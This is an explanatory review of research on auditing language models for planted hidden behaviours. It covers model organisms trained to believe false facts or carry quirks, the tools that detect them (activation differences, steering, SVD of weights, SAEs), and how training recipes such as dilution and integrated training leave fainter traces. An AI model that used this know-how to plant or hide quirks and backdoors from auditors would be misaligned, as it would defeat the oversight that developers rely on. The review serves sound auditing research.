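Averaging over all 10,000 texts gives one vector, δ̄, for each of the five positions. The averaging mostly cancels out whatever is specific to a single text, leaving a shift that the fine-tuned model makes regardless of the input.

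This vector is a list of numbers, so the auditor needs a way to turn it into words. The logit lens converts it directly into a prediction of the next token. Patchscope, an older technique, uses a short prompt that demonstrates copying ("man" to "man", "1135" to "1135", "hello" to "hello") and ends with a question mark. The auditor replaces the model's activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of δ̄, and the model tends to continue the pattern with a word that the vector represents. Since the example words can show up in the answer, Minder and colleagues ran three versions of the prompt and kept only tokens that ranked high in all of them. They used another language model to choose the scale that gave the most coherent set of tokens.

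Steering works as it does in AuditBench, except that the added vector is δ̄. The auditor adds it at every position while the fine-tuned model answers 20 ordinary chat prompts, and scales it up as far as possible while keeping the text coherent. When one prompt asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained to love cats answered with a "cozy cat coffee".

Patchscope gave tokens such as "Culinary" and "masterful" for one of the cake models. Across the organisms, between 20 and 80 percent of Patchscope's top 20 tokens were relevant to the training subject at the most informative position. A language model that was given the subject judged relevance. Two other judges rated many individual tokens differently, but all three found far more relevant tokens in the difference between the two models' activations than in the average activations of either model alone.

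The white-box tools in AuditBench read only the fine-tuned model, and that model's average activations show much less of the training subject than the difference between its activations and the base model's does. The trace should therefore help tools that compare the two models more than tools that read only one.

### What an agent did with the readings

Minder and colleagues tested ADL on 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had been trained on synthetic documents to believe false facts. Six had been trained on harmful advice about medicine, extreme sports or finance, which also made them misbehave on other subjects. Six had been trained to play the Taboo game, and one had picked up a preference for cats from sequences of numbers.

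GPT-5 was the investigator agent. It received the tokens and the steered answers, and could send a limited number of prompts to both the fine-tuned model and the original. For comparison, a second version of the agent could also question both models and saw their normal answers to the 20 chat prompts, but had no ADL readings. A grader scored each agent's description of the training from 1 to 5. A description scored 2 if it got the subject roughly right, and higher scores required details such as the planted facts.

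| Agent | Prompts allowed | Organisms with grade 2 or more | Organisms with grade 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL readings | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With ADL readings | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Questioning only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

With the readings and five prompts, the agent named the broad subject for all but three organisms. This was easy to achieve, since "the model was trained on cake baking" is enough for a score of 2 on a cake organism. The paper's abstract also reports that the agent was over 30 times better at identifying specific details, but that ratio compares 30 percent with 1 percent, and a small change in the 1 percent would change it greatly. The agent missed most of the details on about 70 percent of the organisms.

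The lead also depends on the mix of organisms. Twenty of the 33 had learned from documents. A collection with more Taboo models would have shown a smaller lead, because questioning worked very well on those models, which openly describe the game they are playing. The choice of agent mattered less. Access to ADL remained the strongest influence on the grade when the team repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent and with other graders. A weaker agent gained even more from the readings.

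*Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) criticizes ADL for recovering only a vague description of the subject, and proposes contrastive decoding diffing. At each step of generation, this method amplifies the difference between the next-token scores of the fine-tuned model and the original. It recovered planted facts word for word, including names and numbers. In every model family tested, it also brought out a character who was not part of the planted facts. The model that generated the training documents had invented the character for the story around them.

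A model that developed a bad habit by accident would contain no such character, so a tool that scores well by finding one has detected a by-product of how the test model was trained. Contrastive decoding also works on the models' output scores, without reading their activations. The trace therefore helps any method that can compare the fine-tuned model with its original, not just interpretability tools, but an outside auditor often lacks the original.

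### Why the shift lowers the training loss

Minder and colleagues suspect that the shift is a form of overfitting. Training reduces a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. If every training document is about cakes, the model can reduce its loss by favoring cake-related tokens in every context.

As a simplified example of this incentive, suppose the word "cake" makes up 2 percent of the words in the training documents and 0.1 percent of the words in ordinary web text. The model initially gives "cake" a probability of 0.1 percent in every context, then raises it to 2 percent in every context, taking the difference proportionally from all other words. Its average loss falls by about 0.041 per word (in natural-log units) on the documents and rises by about 0.016 per word on web text, but training only on the documents does not penalize that increase.

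The model could instead raise the probability of "cake" only in texts about baking. On the training documents, this would work exactly as well as raising it everywhere, because they are all about baking. Training favors the selective change only if the data also includes unrelated text.

The explanation predicts that removing the shift should make the fine-tuned model worse on its training documents and better on unrelated text. To test this, Minder and colleagues ran both models on the same text and replaced part of the fine-tuned model's activation with the original's:

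h′ = P · h(original) + (I − P) · h(fine-tuned), where P = δ̄ δ̄ᵀ / ‖δ̄‖²

P is a projection matrix that keeps the part of a vector along δ̄ and discards the rest, while I − P does the opposite. The new activation h′ therefore matches the original model's activation along the direction of the shift and the fine-tuned model's activation in every other direction.

Two dimensions are enough to show the calculation, though real activations have hundreds or thousands. Let δ̄ = (1, 1), so P replaces both numbers in a vector with their average. Suppose the original model's activation on some token is (1, 3) and the fine-tuned model's is (6, 4).

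- The original's part along δ̄ is (2, 2).
- The fine-tuned model's part along δ̄ is (5, 5), which leaves (1, −1).
- The new activation is (2, 2) + (1, −1) = (3, 1).

Fine-tuning had moved this activation by (5, 1), which is (3, 3) along the shift plus (2, −2) perpendicular to it. The replacement undoes the (3, 3) part and keeps the (2, −2) part.

The team made this replacement at every token and measured the effect as the loss with the replacement minus the loss without it, so a positive number means the shift had been helping the model. On the training documents, the effect was clearly positive for all three models tested (small versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma). On unrelated web text, it was negative for Qwen and Llama, so both predicted that text better without the shift. It was slightly positive for Gemma.

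Replacing activations along any direction might disrupt a model, so Minder and colleagues needed a baseline. Random directions would be too easy a comparison, because they may have little effect on later layers. The team instead used differences between the original model's activations at random pairs of tokens in chat data. Replacing activations along 64 of these directions had almost no effect on Qwen and Llama, but a larger effect on Gemma. The team thinks fine-tuning had changed Gemma's activations so much that replacing them along any direction did damage. If so, the result on web text is weak evidence about Gemma either way.

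The gain on the training documents is the weaker evidence of overfitting. Training adjusts a model to predict those documents, so almost any large change it makes should improve those predictions. The loss on unrelated text distinguishes overfitting from useful learning, and it appeared in two of three models. Minder and colleagues say the mechanism remains unclear.

### Diluting the training data

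If the shift comes from training on a single subject, adding unrelated text should reduce it. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 synthetic documents in the training set and added up to 80,000 ordinary web texts. One web text for every ten documents weakened the trace substantially. With two web texts for every document, steered answers from all three models were about as far from the training documents as ordinary answers are. For Qwen, some relevant tokens remained in every mixture.

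At a ratio of one to one, no agent averaged a grade above 2, with or without ADL readings. Of the three outcomes described earlier, this is a shrinking gap. The agent with ADL was far ahead on undiluted organisms, but dilution brought it down to roughly the level of an agent that questioned the models. The experiment does not show questioning overtaking ADL.

Diluting the training data with web text also weakened the planted beliefs. The team measured belief with three tests: a multiple-choice question, an open question about the planted fact, and a task in which the model reads descriptions of two worlds, one where the fact is true and one where it is false, and picks the more plausible. In Llama, the smallest amount of web text reduced the trace to its baseline, but the belief score fell too. Belief fell less in the other two models. Training on fewer documents also reduced the trace and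 weakened the belief. Concept ablation, a technique that suppresses chosen directions in a model's activations during fine-tuning, helped only a little.

Mixing other text into the training data can weaken the trace, but this is of little use if the model then barely believes the planted fact. Slocum and colleagues provide evidence on how deep such a model's belief can be, because their standard recipe mixes 40,000 web texts with 40,000 synthetic documents. They also put a tag at the start of each synthetic document and left the tag out of the loss. Without the web texts and the tag, the models brought up the planted fact in answer to unrelated questions.

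They planted 24 false facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, and compared SDF with a system prompt written to convince the model of the fact and with a direct edit to the model's weights. They judged how deeply the model believed a fact by whether the model used it, whether the belief withstood challenge, and whether the model represented the fact internally the way it represents true statements.

To test whether models used the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the researchers had them write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety rules in commercial kitchens, and estimate a bakery's equipment budget. Both SDF and the system prompt made models use the planted facts in tasks like these, while the weight edits mostly did not. SDF and prompting differed when the researchers challenged the planted facts, either by telling models that they had been trained on something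 false and should reason from first principles, or by having a second model argue against the belief for four turns. Prompted models often dropped the belief, while SDF models mostly kept it and sometimes tried to convince the other model. Letting a model reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering made little difference.

SDF worked less well on claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but recognized it as false when the researchers asked the model to criticize a text that stated the law.

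Slocum and colleagues compared the planted facts with the model's real knowledge using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that use a direction in the activations to separate true statements from false ones. Probes trained on general knowledge classified most of the planted falsehoods as true. In a harder test, the team planted 20 false and 20 true facts in an 8-billion-parameter Llama and trained probes specifically to tell planted falsehoods from true statements. These probes caught most of the falsehoods but did poorly on the most plausible ones, missing every false claim about events after the model's training data ended and three of five about earlier events.

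A probe may succeed for reasons unrelated to belief. One probe relied partly on features that track how normal a text sounds, and the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than web text. The researchers therefore do not treat a successful probe as proof that the model disbelieves the fact.

How deeply a model believes something and how easily an auditor can read the subject from its activations are separate questions. ADL detects that a model has been trained heavily on cakes, but does not test whether the model believes what it learned. A realistic model organism would need to combine a deep belief with a faint trace, which could be possible. Experiments by two groups suggest that this is easier in large models. Minder and colleagues diluted the training data for models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and saw beliefs weaken, whereas Slocum and colleagues found deep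 beliefs in a 70-billion-parameter model trained on diluted data and report that SDF becomes more effective as models grow. The comparison is rough because the two groups' facts and belief tests overlap only partly, and later attempts to remove traces by diluting the data have had mixed results.

### Whether such organisms are poor stand-ins for ordinary training

Minder and colleagues warn that narrowly trained organisms might not be realistic proxies for broader training. Their most direct evidence comes from using ADL to compare the chat versions of three Qwen and Llama models with the pretrained versions. They found no clear trace of the chat training in the activation differences. The one exception was seven Chinese tokens in Qwen, with meanings such as "under the condition", which may or may not reflect its chat training.

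They also looked at three models that other researchers had fine-tuned to interpret biomedical, food and satellite images. Each was trained on a single domain, but less narrowly than the model organisms. These models showed almost no trace, although steering had a small effect and the agent could still describe the training in some cases. The agent could send them only text, so it could not test them on the images they had been trained on.

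In another experiment, the team compared five document-trained organisms with the *pretrained* version of the model instead of the chat version. The difference now included all of the chat training as well as the narrow training that followed it, but the agent identified the planted subject about as well as before. A few tens of thousands of documents on one subject had left a clearer trace than all of the chat training.

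The failure to find a trace of chat training is not conclusive. Minder and colleagues did not have the companies' training data, so they used a public chat dataset instead, and the grader worked from a generic description of chat training. A grader can easily recognize "culinary" as a sign of training on cakes, but hardly any word is a clear sign of chat training. A test that looks for subject words would probably miss a change in manner, such as a tendency to flatter.

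The comparison also covers chat training as a whole, and none of these ordinary models had a known fault to look for. The diluted organisms are closer to ordinary models because their planted fact is one influence among others, but their other data is web text, not the varied conversations and tasks that companies use.

The overfitting explanation suggests that whether a habit leaves a trace depends on how evenly it runs through the training data. If raters prefer flattery in almost every kind of conversation, a constant bias toward flattery lowers the loss nearly everywhere, as a bias toward cakes does in a cake dataset, and it might leave a trace even after broad training. If a model becomes skeptical of AI regulation because of a few hundred conversations among millions, a constant bias toward skepticism would raise the loss on the other conversations by more than it lowered it on those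 few hundred. The dilution results suggest that ADL would find nothing in that case. Nobody has tested this prediction on a real fault.

An undiluted organism is therefore a poor stand-in for a model with a rare, accidental habit, at least when researchers are testing ADL or similar methods, but it is a reasonable stand-in for a model that a customer has fine-tuned on a single subject. The experiments do not show how much the trace helps activation oracles or SAEs, which do not compare two models. AuditBench left model diffing out of its ranking, so the trace that ADL reads is not direct evidence against that ranking.

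### A dominant direction in the weights

Other researchers have looked for traces in the weights themselves, which stay the same whatever the model reads. They subtract the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and apply singular value decomposition (SVD) to the difference, ΔW. SVD writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces, ordered from strongest to weakest:

ΔW = σ₁ u₁ v₁ᵀ + σ₂ u₂ v₂ᵀ + …

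Each piece responds to one direction in the input, v, and pushes the output in one direction, u. The singular value σ gives the strength of the push. For example, the first piece of a weight change with rows (3, 3) and (1, −1) is the matrix with rows (3, 3) and (0, 0), which accounts for 18/20, or 90 percent, of the change's sum of squared entries. For an input of (1, 1), the full change and the first piece both add (6, 0) to the output. For an input of (1, −1), the full change adds (0, 2) and the first piece adds nothing.

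*Watch the Weights* had already linked the top pieces of the weight difference to behaviors that a model acquired in fine-tuning. With this approach, an auditor doesn't need text resembling the unknown training data. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* applied it to the 56 AuditBench organisms, keeping only the dominant direction of each weight difference. The method did substantially better than earlier ones on organisms trained on documents, but stayed near the baseline on those trained on transcripts.

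This split fits the overfitting explanation, because only the transcript recipe mixes in ordinary conversations. But the documents also state the quirk outright and the transcripts do not, so we can't tell from this result which difference matters. The same work also tested adversarial decoding, a black-box method that amplifies differences between the next-token scores of the fine-tuned model and a reference model. It performed as well as the SVD method, which is further evidence that tools don't get their advantage on these organisms from reading a model's internals.

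Work on other organisms has also found planted changes concentrated in one direction. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) used a relative of the SAE that finds features in two models at once. On two organisms trained on documents, one about baking and one about a Kansas abortion vote, a single feature explained most of the effect of fine-tuning. Strengthening the Kansas feature made the model bring up the vote even when the prompt did not mention abortion. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) studied models that misbehave broadly after narrow training. For a model trained on insecure code, projecting out the top singular direction cut the rate of misaligned answers in unrelated conversations to zero, while its score on the coding task fell only from 93.9 to 92.3 percent. In models trained on bad medical advice and on politically biased financial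 advice, the top direction accounted for 60 and 63 percent of the variance, respectively.

Most organisms use LoRA adapters, which limit the weight change to a small number of directions by design, so a concentrated change is not by itself a sign of planting. As the post *svd on weight differences for model auditing* explains, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices. If these are 16 columns wide, the weight change has at most 16 nonzero singular values, even when the original matrix has thousands of rows and columns. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026), which uses SVD to repair abilities that fine-tuning has damaged, treats fine-tuning updates in general as a few strong directions plus noise, and its own checks supported this. The activation traces also appear in organisms whose weights were all trainable, so LoRA does not explain them.

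The dominant direction may not hold the unwanted behavior either. *Shortcuts in the Tail* (Sun and Troitskii, 2026) studied models that learn misleading shortcuts along with the task during ordinary fine-tuning. Removing the weakest pieces of the weight change reduced the models' reliance on shortcuts. Sun and Troitskii suggest, but did not test, that the strongest pieces hold the main patterns of the training data. In the insecure-code model, by contrast, removing the strongest piece removed the misbehavior and left the task intact.

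Both results make sense if the dominant direction of the weight change holds whatever the training data repeats most consistently. In an organism, that is often the planted behavior, because the researchers wrote the data to show it. In ordinary training, an accidental bad habit is more like one of the shortcuts that Sun and Troitskii removed. An auditor who kept only the dominant direction would then discard the part of the weight change that contains the habit. The method could therefore do very well on document-trained organisms but fail on the models it is meant for.

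*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes another difficulty with reading weight changes, this time in searching for triggers, the words that switch on a hidden behavior. Fine-tunes of the same original model all amplify some of the same directions, because those directions belong to the original. Ranking words by how strongly the weight change acts on them is therefore unreliable. Comparing the suspect model with fine-tunes known to be clean solves this, but it requires at least five of them and a separate reference model. Researchers can easily train that many clean versions of an open model with a small adapter, but an auditor checking the full chat training of a frontier model would need five clean versions of that whole process.

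## Whether the recipe still matters when behavior strength is equal

A strong quirk is easier to find than a weak one, whatever recipe produced it. Suppose an auditor asks a model five questions about food. If the model pushes Italian dishes in 80 percent of its answers, the auditor will see the habit at least once in 99.97 percent of such audits (1 − 0.2⁵). If it does so in 12 percent of its answers, the auditor will see the habit in only 47 percent of audits (1 − 0.88⁵). Strength probably helps white-box tools too, because a model that changed more in training should have activations that differ more from the original's.

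AuditBench varies the recipe but does not make the versions of each quirk equally strong. If a tool does better on its document-trained model organisms, that may be because their training leaves a clearer trace or just because their quirks are stronger.

Szablewski and colleagues designed *The Model Organism Lottery* to separate the two explanations. They planted the same quirks with seven recipes and tuned each recipe until the models showed the quirk about equally often. The first version, from July 2026, covered 54 organisms. The current version covers 61, plus 96 models that learned a quirk from another model's answers.

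### Seven recipes at one strength

Each of the three quirks has a trigger and a reaction. Organisms with the cake quirk repeat eight false facts about baking, for example that cakes need a quarter cup of vanilla extract. A second group favors Italian dishes when discussing food, and a third brings up submarines when discussing military topics. The two base models, OLMo 2 and Google's Gemma 3, have about one billion parameters each. OLMo 2's developers have published its whole training pipeline and data.

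Six recipes start from a finished chat model and train it further on transcripts, synthetic documents or DPO preference pairs. Each type of quirk data is used both alone and mixed with an equal amount of unrelated text.

The seventh recipe, integrated training, has no separate planting step. OLMo's developers had put the model through a preference-training stage with 378,301 pairs of replies. Szablewski and colleagues ran that stage again after changing or adding less than 2.5 percent of the pairs, and they did this differently for each quirk:

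- For Italian food, they found pairs whose prompts already concerned food and had a language model rewrite the preferred reply to favor an Italian dish. They left the rejected reply alone.
- For submarines, they took military conversations from other preference datasets. The rewritten reply became the preferred one, and the original preferred reply became the rejected one.
- For cakes, they generated new pairs in which the two replies differ in a single false fact.

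They had first tried the simpler method of swapping the labels on pairs where the rejected reply happened to show the reaction. They dropped it because it works only for quirks already in the data, and because it teaches the model to prefer replies that were rejected for being unhelpful or unsafe.

Integrated training approximates what would have happened if the original data had been consistent with the quirk all along. It also removes the incentive behind the traces described earlier, because more than 97 percent of the pairs have nothing to do with the quirk. The Gemma version is less faithful because the team added OLMo's preference stage to the finished Gemma model and altered that added stage.

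To measure strength, the team gave each model 435 prompts on its trigger subject and had a language model judge the replies. The team then adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data in the other recipes to bring their strength within 5 percentage points of the integrated organism's. The OLMo results leave out two submarine models discussed below.

| Quirk | OLMo before planting | Integrated training | Other recipes |
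|---|---|---|---|
| Cake facts | 3.2% | 30.6% | 23.4–30.6% |
| Italian food | 3.0% | 11.5% | 9.2–14.5% |
| Submarines | 20.7% | 80.5% | 74.9–77.5% |

Behavior strength matches closely except in the document-trained cake models, which fell 6 to 7 points short. The recipes needed very different amounts of training. For Italian food, 224 documents were enough when the model trained on documents alone, while the transcript recipe needed 1,632 examples. The document-trained organisms in AuditBench each trained on 40,000 documents, so the organisms here are much milder.

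Two more checks tested whether the quirks appeared outside the trigger subject. On 1,000 general prompts, no organism in the main analysis showed its quirk in more than 1 percent of replies. Szablewski and colleagues also had an investigator model read replies to unrelated prompts and guess the quirk. It nearly always failed, except on the two OLMo models that had learned about submarines from documents. The team excluded those two because an auditor would not need a white-box tool to find the quirk. The exclusion is fair, but it removes a difference between recipes, since only training on documents made this quirk show up in unrelated replies.

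### What the tools could read

The main tests compare each organism with an earlier version of the model. For activation oracles, both models read 20 prompts unrelated to the quirk, and the oracle describes in words how their activations differ. An investigator that does not know the quirk reads these descriptions and names a behavior, and a judge that knows the quirk marks the answer. Other tests use the logit lens and steering with the activation differences.

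The recipe still mattered a great deal when behavior strength was equal. The widest gap came from the logit lens on the submarine models, scored by the share of next-token probability on words related to the quirk. At the last layer, the score was 69 percent for the OLMo model trained only on transcripts, 21 percent for the one trained only on preference pairs, and 3 percent for the integrated one. All three mention submarines in 75 to 81 percent of their replies on military subjects, so strength cannot explain a twentyfold difference. The gap was smaller elsewhere. In the first version of the study, the most readable recipe scored 1.2 to 20.4 times as high as the least readable one, depending on the quirk and the tool.

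The order of the recipes also changed from quirk to quirk, so there is no general ranking from easy to hard. The most consistent result was that integrated organisms were hard to read. In the first version, they had essentially the lowest or second-lowest score for oracles and for steering on every quirk and both base models. The logit lens gave one exception, on Italian food, where the integrated organism scored highest. That score may be meaningless, because it came from the middle layer, where the appendix reports that the logit lens was at or below the noise level for that quirk.

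This gives limited support to the view that planting a behavior makes the tools look better than they are. Of the seven recipes, integrated training most resembles how a company's model would pick up an accidental habit during its main training. In their summary of the study, Szablewski and colleagues warn that integrated training does not fully solve the problem, and they still expect fully realistic methods to give significantly different results. They changed only one stage of post-training. They expect a quirk planted earlier, such as in pretraining, to be even harder to detect, but they have not tested this.

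The scores are somewhat inflated because each is the best of two or three layers, and the best layer varied without a clear pattern. An auditor who didn't know the answer would have to read every layer and decide which to believe. The error bars on the oracle results are also too narrow, as the paper acknowledges, because the 240 investigator runs per model reuse the same 20 prompts.

### Dilution at equal strength

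Dilution reliably weakened the trace in the earlier experiment with web text, but its effect here was mixed. Across eight comparisons between a diluted and an undiluted organism, dilution lowered oracle accuracy in two, raised it in two and left it unchanged in four. The first version of the paper reported four decreases and two increases, so the tally is not very stable.

The results probably disagree partly because Szablewski and colleagues matched the strength of the quirk. In the earlier experiment, the planted beliefs got weaker along with the trace. Szablewski and colleagues instead trained each diluted organism until its quirk was as strong as its undiluted partner's. This took more quirk examples in four of the eight OLMo pairs, and about two and a half times as many in two of those. Some of the apparent effect of dilution in the earlier experiment may therefore have come from a weaker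 quirk.

Less interesting explanations are also possible. About 36 percent of the dataset used to dilute the transcripts and preference pairs turned out to be duplicates, so the unrelated data was less varied than the team had intended. The tools also performed poorly on the cake organisms under nearly every recipe, so dilution had little room to make their results worse.

The logit lens was more sensitive to dilution. On the submarine models, dilution cut its score from 69 to 16 percent for transcripts and from 21 to 10 percent for preference pairs. Few comparisons on the other quirks were valid, because many scores were below the noise level. If the pattern held more widely, dilution would lower some tools' scores more than others' and could change their ranking. A benchmark builder who adds unrelated text can't assume the test is harder, and needs to measure the strength of the quirk again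 afterwards.

### Data source, base model and training order

For the submarine quirk, the team also made a second set of organisms from different data. The first set used conversations from public datasets with rewritten replies, and the second used conversations written entirely by a language model. The second set was harder to read with all three tools and under every recipe the team tried. Quirk strength does not explain the difference, because the two organisms trained on synthetic preference pairs after the main training were still harder to read, even though they bring up submarines in about 81 percent of replies, against 75 and 78 percent for their counterparts in the first set. Szablewski and colleagues have not determined which feature of the data is responsible.

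This makes it hard to say which recipe a published benchmark used. "Transcript distillation" describes the format and the training method, but two teams can use it to plant the same quirk at the same strength and get organisms of quite different difficulty because they wrote the transcripts differently.

Changing the base model sometimes changed how the recipes ranked. The first version of the study compared OLMo with Gemma in four cases. The rankings were similar on both models for oracles on the submarine quirk and steering on the Italian-food quirk, but not for oracles on the Italian-food quirk or steering on the submarine quirk.

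The team trained the OLMo cake organisms three times, shuffling the data differently each time, and the scores varied much less than they did between recipes. The differences between recipes are therefore unlikely to be luck. This check is limited, though, because the tools scored lowest on the cake quirk, and scores close to zero have little room to vary. The team did not have the resources to repeat the test on the other quirks.

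### Students that learn only from a teacher's answers

Two organisms with the same quirk expression rate can still behave differently in ways the rate does not measure. Szablewski and colleagues suspected this was true of their own organisms and used distillation to investigate.

In distillation, a planted organism (the teacher) answers a set of prompts, and a clean model (the student) trains on those answers. Here OLMo teachers had Gemma students and vice versa. The student sees only the teacher's answers, so it can inherit the behavior but not the internal changes that the recipe made in the teacher. Using different base models helps keep those changes out, because a student with the same base model as the teacher might pick up more than the answers convey, as happens in subliminal learning.

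All the prompts concern the teacher's trigger subject. Half of the 96 students also trained on the teacher's answers to general questions. The team stopped each student's training when its quirk was about as strong as its teacher's. They left out nine students, eight because their teachers were document-trained submarine models and one because its answers were incoherent.

Oracle accuracy was 41.1 percent for the trained organisms and 16.3 percent for the students that copied them. The students showed the quirks almost as strongly as their teachers. Their rates averaged about 2 to 6 points lower on submarines and were close on the other two quirks. That difference seems too small to explain such a large drop in accuracy, so much of what the oracles picked up in the trained organisms probably came from how the researchers had planted the quirks.

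The students are not a neutral baseline, however, because training on another model's answers is itself a recipe. The team did not filter the teachers' answers, so the quirk appeared in only about one in eight of the answers used to train a student of an Italian-food teacher. In the usual transcript recipe, every quirk example shows it. Training on the unfiltered answers therefore rewards a constant lean toward Italian food less, which may be why the student ends up with a fainter trace. An accidental habit in real training data would probably also show up in only some examples, so the students could be the more realistic test in this respect.

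One group of students was easy to read. Their teachers had no planted quirk and instead followed a written instruction to show it, and the team removed that instruction before training the students. Oracles scored very well on the instructed models, and higher on their students than on the students of trained organisms. Szablewski and colleagues conclude that distillation does not always reduce readability. But the instructed models and some of their students also brought up the quirk where it did not belong, and an investigator could easily identify some of the students from their ordinary replies. The higher oracle scores may come from that leakage.

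### Side effects that the expression rate misses

Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note from 2026, shows that a single rate can leave out a lot. The team ran AuditBench's document-trained Qwen models without the system prompt that tells them they are PRISM-4. Of 18,584 replies, 15.2 percent still mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker. In a sample of 300 of these, 41 percent were unrelated to the prompt, and about half of those also stated the hidden quirk as if it were documented fact. That is roughly 3 percent of all replies, so an auditor who sent a hundred unrelated prompts could expect to see the quirk stated about three times.

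The quirk expression rate doesn't measure this kind of leak. A document-trained and a transcript-trained organism could have the same rate, and one could be much easier to audit by chance. Szablewski and colleagues caught the problem in their submarine models only because they also tested replies to unrelated prompts.

Arcadia Alignment also found that almost every organism it tested had less consistent preferences than its base model, and that some Qwen organisms no longer used their reasoning format properly. A member of the AuditBench team replied that they had deliberately trained the Qwen models without reasoning and that their main results came from Llama. This probably explains the broken reasoning but not the leaked documents. Another commenter thought that "fried" was too strong a word and that most of the benchmark evidence was weak. On this view, the organisms are still decent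 assistants, but their quirks are too salient for testing auditors. This milder criticism is the one that matters for ranking tools.

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, studied whether such side effects come with a strong belief or with the recipe. Their recipe, grafting, trains on the synthetic documents before the model has become a chatbot. It takes the pretrained version of the model, measures the weight change Δ that the documents cause, and adds this change to the finished chat model:

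θ(grafted) = θ(chat) + Δ = θ(pretrained) + Δ + (θ(chat) − θ(pretrained))

The right-hand side approximates a model that learned from the documents first and then went through its ordinary chat training, without rerunning that training. The match is inexact because the new beliefs would have changed the effect of real chat training.

Grafted models had milder side effects than models trained on documents in the ordinary way. They were better at telling real companies and people from made-up ones that the documents never mention. On Llama 3.3 70B with four AuditBench quirks, however, they also showed the planted behavior less, scoring 42.5 out of 100 before concealment training, compared with 74.6 for the ordinary recipe and 27.2 for the untouched model. The side effects might have been milder because grafting changed the models less.

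To check this, Nutter and colleagues planted five false facts in Qwen3-14B and stopped the ordinary recipe early, once that model's belief score reached the grafted model's. Higher numbers are better in the last three columns.

| Model | Belief in the false facts | General ability | Telling real from made-up | Consistent preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 9.8 | 78.9 | 87.3 | 65.3 |
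| Ordinary recipe, full training | 92.8 | 63.6 | 67.4 | 30.6 |
| Ordinary recipe, stopped early | 84.2 | 66.3 | 60.3 | 33.1 |
| Grafted | 81.8 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 60.1 |

Stopping early repaired very little, and the model became worse at telling real things from made-up ones. When belief was nearly equal, the recipe caused most of the damage. The comparison involves one model and five claims, and it measures side effects, not how well auditing tools work. Still, it agrees with the results on the 1-billion-parameter organisms, and Nutter and colleagues also call for comparing recipes at matched strength.

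### Why SAEs gave little signal

Scores from the oracle, steering and logit lens tests rose above the noise, but SAE scores mostly did not. Szablewski and colleagues leave SAEs out of the main results in the current version of the paper.

The team used ready-made SAEs, which exist for Gemma but not for OLMo. The SAE they chose splits the activations at layer 22 of 26 into 16,384 features, each with a published label. They ran twelve organisms and the original Gemma on 50 general-knowledge prompts unrelated to the quirk. For each prompt, they took up to 150 of the features that fine-tuning had strengthened most and had a judge decide from the labels which were relevant to the quirk. The score is the share of these features judged relevant.

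Labels are often broad enough to match a quirk by accident. To account for this, the team ran the submarine judge on the Italian-food organisms and the Italian-food judge on the submarine organisms, and used the scores to set a noise level for each quirk. Only one of the twelve organisms exceeded its noise level, with a share of 6.2 percent against 5.7 percent. The best Italian-food organism reached 7.0 percent, below its noise level of 7.5 percent. Each noise level is rough because it is based on only seven control scores.

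The SAEs did better on prompts about the trigger subject. On these prompts, all five submarine organisms tested scored above the noise level when the team compared them with the original model. Without the comparison, even ordinary Gemma scored above the noise level, presumably because a question about war activates war-related features in any model. An auditor would also have to suspect military topics already to choose such prompts.

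This result comes from one SAE at one layer of a small model, with labels that other people wrote for general use. Unlike the SAE in the 2025 hidden-objective game, it was not trained on the quirk data. The two results are therefore compatible, and neither shows how well SAEs would work on a frontier model.

### Scores on different scales

It would be natural to put the four tools side by side and ask which one won. The scores do not allow this.

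| Tool | What the score measures | Does an investigator have to guess the quirk? |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | Share of judge verdicts that accept the investigator's answer | Yes |
| Steering | Grade of the investigator's answer, from 1 to 5 | Yes |
| Logit lens | Share of next-token probability on relevant words | No |
| SAE | Share of strengthened features with relevant labels | No |

An oracle accuracy of 41 percent and a logit lens score of 69 percent are not comparable because they measure different things. The logit lens score means that a judge who already knows the quirk can find many related words in the output. An auditor without that knowledge might overlook those words or follow the wrong ones, so the score is not the share of cases an auditor would solve. The SAEs also ran only on Gemma, while most of the other tests used OLMo.

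The study therefore gives much stronger evidence about recipes than about tools. For a given tool and quirk, every recipe is scored on the same scale, so a twentyfold difference between recipes is real. The evidence about tools is only indirect, since different tools rank the recipes differently and the gap between two tools must therefore depend somewhat on the recipe. Testing whether the ranking of tools ever changes with the recipe would take an experiment in which one investigator uses each tool and submits guesses that are scored on a common scale, as in AuditBench, with organisms matched for strength as they are here. These studies include no such experiment.

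### The advantage of a reference model

Nearly all of the strongest readings required a second model for comparison. On the OLMo submarine organism trained on transcripts alone, the logit lens put 69 percent of the probability on relevant words when applied to the difference between the organism and its reference model, but about 0.001 percent when applied to the organism by itself.

The recipe's effect also depends on whether auditors have a reference model. With one, oracles found the Italian-food quirk far more easily under some recipes than others, but without one, their scores were roughly the same for every recipe. A developer whose auditors have no reference model would therefore learn little from rankings of recipes or tools that researchers obtained with one.

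The choice of reference also matters. The main tests use the last checkpoint that all the recipes share, which for OLMo is the model just before its preference stage. The alternative is a sibling model that went through the ordinary preference stage with the data in a different order and was never trained on the quirk. The two references often gave similar results for oracles and steering, but they gave very different results for the logit lens.

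Even a company that has kept its earlier checkpoints may not have one without the behavior in question. Szablewski and colleagues point out that many real frontier models lack such a natural reference. If the behavior developed gradually over several stages of training, every recent checkpoint would have some of it.

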